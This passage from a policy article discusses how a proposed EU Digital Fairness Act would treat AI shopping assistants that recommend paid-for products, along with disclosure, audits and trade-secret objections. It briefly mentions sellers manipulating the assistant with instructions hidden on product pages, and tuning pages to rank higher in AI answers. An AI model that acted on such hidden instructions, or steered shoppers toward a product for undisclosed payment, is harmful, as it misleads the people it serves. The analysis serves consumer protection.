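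The article may also exclude an assistant that only recommends B and sends the shopper elsewhere to pay, because it covers software that can take actions with legal effects. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech news report from CIOtrends, cites the law firm Bristows as saying that a commission the provider receives only after a completed sale might not count as payment for proposing the product. William Fry notes that the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces does not mention sellers who manipulate the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. If the agent recommended B because of such a trick, the operator would have no payment from B's maker to disclose.

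The new investigative powers might matter more than the disclosure. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could make test purchases, inspect companies and require them to explain their algorithms, according to National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*. The Commission could therefore repeat the auditors' matched requests and also examine records that auditors cannot see. Fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

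### Trade secrets, gaming and the case for existing law

Companies can reasonably object that publishing their full ranking formulas, including the weights, would give trade secrets to competitors. But a shopper or regulator does not need the weights to learn whether B would have come first without the payment. The company can run the ranking with and without the payment and report the result. It can give more sensitive records to an auditor in confidence. The DSA lets companies ask for changes to a researcher's request if the request would expose trade secrets. The proposed act would let courts and authorities order evidence about how an online practice works, with similar protection for trade secrets.

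A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, argues that once there are signs of an unfair practice, the trader should have to explain them and disclose the relevant evidence, because digital services can hide attempts to steer people. Under such a rule, an outside audit showing that the assistant persistently recommends B, the worse pair, for no apparent reason could be enough to require the company to explain why. The audit would not have to prove the cause itself.

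The other objection is that sellers who know what a system rewards can tailor their listings to it, and shoppers may get worse advice. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms reflects part of this argument by exempting companies from disclosing details that would let sellers deceive consumers by manipulating search results. But sellers can still experiment without this information. Qiu and Mei cite research in which adding quotations, citations and statistics to a web page increased its visibility in AI answers by up to about 40 per cent. Large sellers can afford many such experiments, so secrecy may disadvantage small sellers and shoppers most.

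That reply does not justify publishing exact weights, which would make manipulation easier for everyone. It does support disclosing payments, because a seller can't rewrite a listing to exploit a rival's payment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues faced the same dilemma, since their findings could help companies appear in AI recommendations. They published the findings because they considered the information necessary for independent audits and consumer protection.

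DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, argued that recent legislation already deals with many of the problems. In March 2026, before the proposal appeared, it urged the Commission to pause and refocus the act, with stronger enforcement as a priority, and noted that the Commission's own review board had found the evidence for the act insufficient. The earbuds case partly supports this view. EU law already bans hidden payments for B's ranking if the recommendation counts as a search result, and the general ban on misleading practices may cover the slanted praise. But regulators can enforce these rules only if they can find violations, and the records of a hidden payment belong to the company that hid it.
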